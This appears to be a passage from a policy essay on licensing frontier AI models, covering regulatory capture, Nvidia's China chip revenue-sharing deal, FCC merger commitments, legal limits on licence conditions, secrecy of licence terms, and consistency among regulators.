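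A licence that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most small developers, and a company that can afford to develop such a model can usually afford the application too. The harder case is a new company that develops a nearly as capable model on a small budget. The regulator could charge it a lower fee, publish standard tests and let it reuse evidence from similar models. It should still require the company to test for dangerous abilities, since a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

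Pressure may also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, doctors, universities, banks and media companies, and that a central AI regulator could end up protecting them from competition. This seems a stronger objection to licensing AI tools for each profession than to licensing frontier models. Medical associations would have a strong interest in who may offer an AI diagnosis, but little to gain from a rule on how developers protect model weights.

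### Are general rules captured less?

Companies also lobby over general rules. Stigler tested his theory on American states' 1930s weight limits for lorries, and argued that the strength of farming and railway interests helped explain why the limits differed. In a 2006 study of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments, Yackee and Yackee found that agencies tended to change their final rules to suit businesses that commented, but not to suit other groups.

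AI companies have also worked hard to influence legislation. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. In 2025 technology investors and executives launched a US political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

A company gets the whole benefit of a favourable condition in its own licence, but it shares the benefit of a favourable general rule with competitors that may have paid nothing towards the lobbying. This should make companies lobby less for general rules. However, there are only about five frontier developers, so they can easily share the cost, and one success changes the rule for all of them.

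Competitors are more likely to resist a favour to one company than one to the whole industry. If the regulator lets one of five developers skip an expensive test, the other four face a competitive disadvantage and will probably complain. If a general rule drops the test for everyone, all five save money and none has a commercial reason to object. Individual licences may therefore be less prone to capture than general rules in this respect, provided competitors can see each other's terms.

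### A share of Nvidia's sales

In April 2025 the US government barred Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from such sales. By late 2025 it was letting Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to vetted Chinese customers in return for 25%.

The 25% figure came from bargaining, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that President Trump had first demanded 50%. Huang suggested 15% and accepted when Trump decided on 25%. He said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share from sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips.

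Export controls exist largely to keep dangerous technology away from people who might use it against the United States. Vetting customers serves this purpose, as would a cap on chip numbers, but taking 25% of Nvidia's price does not limit what a Chinese army laboratory can do with a chip. The share also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, sales of 580,000 H200s would bring the government about $3.6 billion.

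Nvidia and the government both gained from the deal, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chance to compete in China "a big gift". The people whom the chips might endanger had no part in the talks. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected to the original 15% agreement, saying "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue".

The Commerce Department approved the shipment of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In July, Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

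China was also deciding case by case which imports to allow. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under Chinese import licences. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. An American licence therefore didn't guarantee Nvidia a sale.

Congress provided the main check on these deals. Export licence records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets a committee chairman release them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that Mast, a Republican, had done so on 19 November 2026. Huang's later interview under oath revealed how he and Trump had bargained, but he also said "I do not recall" 138 times, according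 to the committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Mast belongs to the president's party, so this kind of oversight doesn't always depend on which party controls Congress. But it requires a chairman who wants to use the power, and in this case it came almost a year after the first of these approvals.

The payments may also be illegal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a port charge of 0.125% of the value of exported goods. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for considering a licence application. In January 2026 the administration introduced a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The tariff can apply to chips passing through the country on their way from Taiwan to China, so the administration can describe the charge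 as a tax on imports. Nvidia has little reason to challenge this in court, because it could lose the Chinese market even if it won.

### The FCC's merger commitments

Radio licences give officials leverage too. When two companies with radio licences merge, the FCC must decide whether transferring the licences serves the public interest. A company waiting to complete a deal worth billions will agree to many demands. In May 2025 the FCC approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of Frontier, a broadband company, a day after Verizon promised to end its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. T-Mobile made a similar promise in July, shortly before the FCC approved two of its deals.

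The conditions on Skydance's takeover of Paramount, the owner of the broadcaster CBS, came closer to controlling speech. Skydance promised to have no diversity programmes, to offer a range of political viewpoints and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to examine complaints of bias. The FCC approved the deal by two votes to one on 24 July 2025. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over a CBS interview. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, accused the FCC of interfering in newsroom decisions in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

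Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, defended the promises about diversity programmes by arguing that such programmes are discriminatory. The practice of obtaining promises from companies predates him. When Comcast took over NBCUniversal in 2011, the FCC obtained a commitment to offer cheap broadband to poor families. Many people would welcome that commitment, but it also went beyond the effects of the merger. Officials of both parties find asking a company for a promise easier than asking Congress to pass a law.

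The promises have outlasted the approvals. In September 2025 CBS appointed its ombudsman, Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of a conservative think tank. In December, while waiting for approval to buy radio spectrum, AT&T told the FCC that it had dropped its diversity programmes. AT&T could see what other companies had promised, so the FCC did not need to write a rule.

### What British law lets officials demand

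British courts have a clear test for conditions on permission to build or change the use of land. In *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), the House of Lords held that a condition must serve a planning purpose, relate fairly and reasonably to the development, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it.

In the Newbury case, the council had let a company store synthetic rubber in two wartime aircraft hangars on condition that it demolished them within about ten years. Removing ugly buildings was a proper planning purpose, but the condition was invalid because it had nothing to do with using the hangars as a warehouse.

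A later case is closer to Nvidia's. The developer of a wind turbine in Gloucestershire offered 4% of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council took the offer into account when it gave planning permission. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the payments had no planning purpose and did not relate to the use of the land. It made no difference that the developer had offered the money freely or that it would have gone to good causes.

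These cases apply directly only to planning. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* in 1968, the House of Lords applied a broader principle of English law, that ministers must use their statutory powers to promote the purposes of the Act that granted those powers. An AI licence could therefore limit who uses a model that can attack computer networks, but it could not require the developer to build a data centre in the minister's constituency unless Parliament had made regional investment one of the Act's purposes.

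### Property and speech in the United States

The US Supreme Court has a similar test for permits that require an owner to give up property. In *Nollan v California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials let a family replace their beach house on the condition that the public could walk across their beach. The officials said the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, but a path along the beach would not restore that view. The Court struck down the condition because it lacked an "essential nexus" with the harm.

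*Dolan v City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of "rough proportionality". A city had told the owner of a plumbing shop to give up land for a cycle path before she could enlarge the shop. A larger shop would bring more customers and traffic, so the path was connected to the expansion, but the city had not shown that it was proportionate to the extra traffic. In 2013 the Court extended both tests to demands for money.

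These cases may give an AI developer only limited protection, because they concern land, and judges may see permission to sell a product as a benefit that the government can grant on terms. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the Environmental Protection Agency require pesticide companies to submit trade secrets if they wanted to sell their products. It made an exception for secrets that companies had submitted while the law promised to protect them. An AI regulator could probably demand a developer's test results in a similar way, but it should first decide what it will keep confidential.

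The First Amendment is a more promising defence for developers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects training algorithms that engineers discuss with each other and text that people produce with a model, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine. Where the protection applies, a licence to release a model could count as a prior restraint, a government requirement to get permission before speaking. They expect courts to accept such a licence if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify a refusal.

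Much would depend on what the regulator tests for. A rule on protecting a model from theft has nothing to do with the views it expresses. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons restricts text on a certain subject, so Mark and Scher think a court might require the government to show that the rule is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. They think the government could meet this standard, partly because the Supreme Court has already allowed limits on speech that helps terrorist groups. A condition requiring a chatbot to speak more kindly of the president would almost certainly fail.

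Officials can also violate the First Amendment by applying pressure in private. In *NRA v Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. But in 2025 an appeals court held that the regulator was personally immune from the claim because the law had not been clear enough at the time, though the Supreme Court's ruling has since made it clearer for other officials.

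An agency also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect a statute to clearly grant any power of great economic and political importance that an agency claims. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license frontier models. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to revenue in February 2026, when it held that a president's emergency power to regulate imports did not include imposing tariffs. Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow. American courts have accepted principles as vague as the "public interest", but a US law that let an agency set whatever conditions it "considers appropriate", as the British gangmaster law does, would invite a challenge.

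### Making the limits work

A developer will seldom go to court over an improper condition if its model loses value every week it waits, and it may have to deal with the same officials about its next model. Suing can also put the licence itself at risk, even if the company is right. In 1974 Royco Homes challenged a London council that would let it build flats only if it rented them first to people on the council's housing waiting list. The court agreed that the council was trying to pass its own housing duties to the company, but cancelled the whole planning permission along with the conditions.

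An AI licensing law could let a developer accept its licence, release the model and appeal against a single condition. The condition would stay in force during the appeal if suspending it could endanger people. A demand for money or for a change in hiring policy would not meet that test, so the appeal tribunal could suspend it at once.

The law could also list the subjects that conditions may cover. EU telecoms law does this for the general authorisation that lets companies run networks, and it limits administrative charges to the cost of running the scheme. A list for frontier AI might include access, testing, security, incident reports and shutdown. But a fixed list may omit a danger that nobody has foreseen, which is the problem licensing is supposed to solve. Parliament could let the regulator add subjects that would lapse after six months unless Parliament approved them.

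These limits would achieve little if they applied only to conditions that officials formally impose. Verizon offered its promises to the FCC in a letter, and the wind turbine's developer volunteered its 4%. The British court considered whether the offer was relevant, regardless of who had suggested it. An AI law should apply the same test to every commitment a developer makes while waiting for permission.

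## Secrecy and unequal treatment

Nobody can challenge an improper condition without knowing it exists. A legislature has to publish a general rule, because the companies it covers could not otherwise obey it. A condition on one company's licence works even if only the regulator and that company know about it, so outsiders may never see it.

### Why conditions stay private

Applicants give regulators information that rivals would pay for, such as how a product works and where it fails. If the regulator published all of it, companies would reveal as little as they could. Some details would also help criminals. In the illustrative licence for a frontier model, thieves could use the list of data centres to find the weights, and the exact limit on outgoing data to work out how slowly to copy them to stay under it.

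Bargaining is a weaker reason for secrecy than trade secrets or security, which can justify withholding particular facts. Companies and officials speak more freely in private, but an official may also want to hide a concession from the next applicant, who would ask for the same thing, and avoiding that awkward comparison doesn't justify secrecy.

When licence terms are secret, a developer's rivals can't tell whether their own terms are unusually harsh. A court can't decide whether a regulator singled out one developer without seeing what it required of the others, and the public can't tell a sensible compromise from a favour. Conner notes that it is unclear even who has access to the text of the unpublished American framework for frontier models.

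### Waymo's permit file

Early in 2021 Waymo applied to California's DMV for a permit to deploy driverless cars, and marked parts of its application confidential. That October the DMV told the company that someone had requested the file under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied a version with its secrets blacked out, and the DMV passed it on to the requester. According to GovTech, the redactions completely hid some of the DMV's own questions.

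The requester challenged some of the redactions. On 20 January 2022 Waymo agreed to release a little more, but the DMV said it would have to release the rest unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued the next day.

In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the Sacramento County Superior Court granted Waymo a preliminary injunction on 22 February. In California the owner of a trade secret can refuse to disclose it, unless secrecy would tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The judge had no evidence of either and thought Waymo's chance of winning the case was very high. But only Waymo had presented evidence. The DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared in court.

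Some of the material would plainly have helped competitors, because it described how the cars carry out basic driving tasks. The material also covered how the cars interact with Waymo's support staff, which might be useful to a fire crew stuck behind a stalled car. The exception for injustice lets a court consider public safety, but somebody has to make the argument. A company will nearly always pay a lawyer to protect its secrets, whereas an agency has little to gain from fighting a company it regulates. An AI licensing law could provide for an independent advocate to argue for disclosure in such cases.

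### What a public register contains

Section 10 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to keep a public register of authorisations. For each one, the section expressly requires only the identity of the company responsible for the vehicle, not the conditions, the reasons for them or the places where the vehicle may drive itself. A generous reading would require the register to include each authorisation's full text, but the wording leaves this open.

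The transport secretary must also amend the register as soon as possible after varying, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, so the register must reflect a change to a condition even if it never listed that condition. A minister could choose to publish far more, and the permitted locations would be the most useful addition for other road users.

### Publishing reasons: medicines

Drug regulators publish much more about their decisions, and the European Medicines Agency has gone further than the FDA. It publishes an assessment report explaining its reasoning on each medicine it evaluates for the whole EU. It usually also publishes a report or a set of questions and answers when it refuses a medicine or the company withdraws the application, according to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. Companies must justify each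 passage they want to keep confidential, and the agency makes the final decision.

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For years it mostly treated these letters as confidential and left companies to describe them. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* cites a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the letters' 687 reasons for rejection, or 14%.

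Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to begin a review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that applicants did not disclose 84.5% of those letters and revealed only 5.4% of the reasons. This secrecy harms other drug companies as well as investors and patients. The FDA said in July 2025 that drug companies kept making similar mistakes because nobody shared the lessons of earlier rejections.

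That month the agency put more than 200 letters in a public database. All of them concerned drugs that the FDA had later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September the FDA went much further, releasing 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish future letters promptly.

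The promise lasted about seven months, until the FDA paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned for notice before each release. Publication resumed in July. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, quotes a lawyer who thinks that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations. The government planned to propose a rule in October to give publication a firmer legal basis, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026). By 12 November the FDA appeared to have paused publication again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

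The agency publishes the letters voluntarily and could stop, and the commissioner who championed this policy has left. Cost can also discourage publication. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner, considered publishing the letters and decided against it. He later wrote that the obstacle was the staff time needed to remove confidential material, not the industry's objections. An AI law could require the regulator to publish each decision by a fixed date, and could reduce the work by making developers put confidential information in a separate part of the application.

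### When a difference is fair

If a regulator publishes its licences, readers will see that the terms differ between holders. That is not unfair in itself, since the main reason for licensing case by case is to fit the terms to the holder. A difference is justified if the regulator can point to a fact about the company or its product that is relevant to the licence's purpose. For example, a developer might have to guard its model's weights more closely because the model is unusually good at cyberattacks.

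A difference between two licences' conditions is arbitrary if it depends on which official handled the application, or on something irrelevant such as whether the company might later hire that official. One test is to remove the names from both applications and ask a different official to write conditions for them. If the new official also treats them differently, and for the same reason, the difference is probably justified.

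Timing makes equal treatment harder. A regulator learns from the first licence it issues and should write a better second one, so the second developer may face stricter terms for the same risk. That is reasonable for a while, but the regulator should bring the first licence into line when it comes up for renewal. Otherwise, the first developer will keep an advantage merely because it applied early.

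### The King County experiment

An experiment by Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, shows how much can depend on the individual official. He worked with the health department of King County, which includes Seattle and has about 11,000 food businesses with permits (Elias and Ho, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). Starting in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food-safety inspectors to a peer review programme, while the other half carried on as before.

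For 16 weeks, each inspector in the programme spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. They visited restaurants together, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. The group also met weekly to study the parts of the health code that caused the most confusion and to develop guidance on them.

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) reports that the paired inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, despite seeing identical conditions. In one restaurant, two inspectors saw the kitchen use raw eggs in a Caesar salad dressing and disagreed about whether to cite a violation. Inspectors differed over how serious a risk was and what the code meant. Their disagreement is perhaps not surprising, since the model code on which such rules draw is nearly 800 pages long.

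The researchers then analysed more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the group's members became more consistent with one another. Ho is a little more cautious about this second result, writing that peer review "appeared to decrease variability". King County has since made peer review standard practice.

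The researchers assigned inspectors at random, so the programme probably caused the increase. But the experiment can't show that the inspectors became more accurate, since the strict ones may have been too strict to begin with. Officials who write licence conditions might disagree even more, because they have more freedom than inspectors, who apply rules that somebody else has written.

Officials in other fields also vary widely in their decisions. In an article about the experiment, Ho and his co-author Becky Elias, who manages the county's food programme, cite figures from nuclear safety, where individual inspectors detect anywhere from under 10% to over 60% of violations. Immigration judges in New York granted asylum in anywhere from 6% to 91% of their cases, although the court assigned cases without regard to their merits. Nuclear inspection is more like an AI regulator's work, but the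 asylum figures are better evidence of arbitrariness, because differences between the cases are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

Inconsistency among officials who write permits is harder to measure, because two of them rarely assess the same application. An AI regulator could measure its own inconsistency by occasionally giving the same application to two teams and comparing the conditions they propose.

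### What each remedy can fix

The easiest remedy is to publish standard conditions, so that every developer can see the starting point and only departures from it need negotiation. But a common text does not guarantee equal treatment, since inspectors in King County applied the same health code differently. Standard conditions also can't cover the unusual models for which a regulator most needs individual licences.

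The regulator should therefore give written reasons whenever it departs from the standard terms, and the law should require those reasons to name specific evidence, such as "this model can copy itself to another server in 30% of tests". A court can check that fact, and the next applicant can argue that its own model is different. A phrase like "in view of the overall risk" is too vague for either purpose.

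Officials could keep these reasons in a precedent file, a searchable record of past conditions and why the regulator imposed them. This would help them treat similar cases alike, even after the people who decided the earlier ones had left. A regulator might also make policy through one company's licence, as *Chenery* allows American agencies to do, and a public file would let rivals find that policy. The industry has only about five frontier developers, so readers could guess which one each entry described even if the names were removed. Following a precedent can also repeat a bad decision, so officials should be free to depart from it if they explain why.

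Peer review reduces differences between officials and takes a moderate amount of staff time. Two inspectors on one visit do the work of one, so working in pairs one day a week uses about a tenth of each participant's time, plus the meetings. In the loss model above, suppose that peer review halved the regulator's random errors (an invented figure) and raised the cost of each review by a tenth. The loss from case-by-case decisions would fall from 5.25 to about 3.8, below the 4.33 for a rule that lawmakers revise every year. Peer review would do little to correct a bias that all the officials share.

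Outside reviewers might notice such a bias, but they are harder to organise. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* describes a three-year experiment in which 336 scientific experts commented on US patent applications. The researchers had to edit the comments to meet the patent office's requirements before submitting them. An AI regulator would also have to make sure the outside experts did not work for a competitor.

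A developer has reason to appeal against a condition that is too harsh, but not against one that is too lenient. Appeals could catch favouritism only if the law also let competitors or members of the public appeal, and if they could see the condition first. British law on automated vehicles gives companies a right of appeal if the transport secretary changes an authorisation against their will. For the original decision, section 11 of that law only allows ministers to make regulations about reviews and appeals.

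Some information has to stay secret under any procedure, but the regulator can put it in a confidential annex and publish the rest of the licence. The table shows how the regulator might divide the illustrative licence for a frontier model.

| Condition | Published | In the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | The maximum number, the kinds of organisation and the grounds for widening access | Customers' names and how the developer verifies them |
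| Evaluations | The tester, the abilities tested and whether the model passed | The test questions and detailed results |
| Weight security | The duty to limit outgoing data, and the dates of past inspections | The locations and the exact limit |
| Incident reports | The deadline and a yearly count of incidents | Details of flaws that the developer has not yet fixed |
| Suspension | The grounds, the maximum length and the reasons for any suspension | Evidence that would help an attacker |

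An oversight body, such as a legislative committee or an auditor with security clearance, should be able to read every annex. It could compare developers' terms and report that one had an easier test than the others for no stated reason, without publishing the test. But it could not help a new company prepare its application, and it might not read the annexes. Nvidia's export licence became public only because one committee chairman chose to release it. The regulator should therefore have to send each annex to the oversight body within a fixed time.

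### How special conditions become general rules

Aviation regulators have long turned repeated conditions into general rules. When the FAA sets special conditions for an unusual aircraft, they must make it as safe as the general standards would make an ordinary one. The agency publishes these conditions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so Boeing can read what the FAA requires of Airbus.

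One set of special conditions deals with computers that affect the forces on an aircraft's structure. A modern flight control system can reduce the strain that a gust puts on the wings, but if the system fails in flight, the wings may have to bear more. The conditions required manufacturers to show that the structure was strong enough with the system working and after it had failed. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that made these requirements general, notes that the agency had been applying them for more than 20 years.

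| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2005 | The European regulator adopts similar requirements as a general standard |
| 4 August 2017 | The FAA publishes special conditions on the subject for one design |
| 24 March 2022 | The FAA publishes another set |
| 8 December 2022 | The FAA proposes a general rule |
| 27 August 2024 | The FAA publishes the final rule, section 25.302 |
| 26 September 2024 | The rule takes effect |

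The 2017 conditions became general law seven years later, almost 19 years after the Europeans had acted. The formal rulemaking took only about 20 months, so most of the delay came before the FAA proposed the rule.

The long wait did produce useful evidence. The FAA's proposal was simpler than the special conditions and stricter in some places. Manufacturers did not object to a general rule but wanted it to match the European one, which closely resembled the special conditions. The FAA largely agreed, because experience with many aircraft had shown that the special conditions were safe enough. But it refused several commenters' request to exclude single failures that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable, because it thought this would reduce safety.

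The FAA has not yet finished doing the same for cybersecurity. It published special conditions on unauthorised access to aircraft systems for the Airbus A350 (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2014) and the A330 (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2018). In August 2024 it proposed a general rule, which it expected to save time and money while keeping the same level of safety (FAA, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, 2024). On 1 June 2026 it issued another set of special conditions, for Boeing 757s that Honeywell had modified (FAA, 2026). It had still not sent the final rule to the White House budget office for approval on that date, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

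Aviation can tolerate this pace because manufacturers build the same aircraft for decades and anyone can read the special conditions in the meantime. Frontier models change too quickly for that, so an AI licensing law could set a deadline. Once the regulator had put substantially the same condition into three developers' licences, it would have a year to propose a general rule or publish its reasons for continuing case by case. Three licences would cover most of the frontier industry, so waiting for more would add little evidence. The oversight body should decide whether conditions are substantially the same, because regulatory officials who wanted to keep their discretion could otherwise avoid the deadline by changing a few words.
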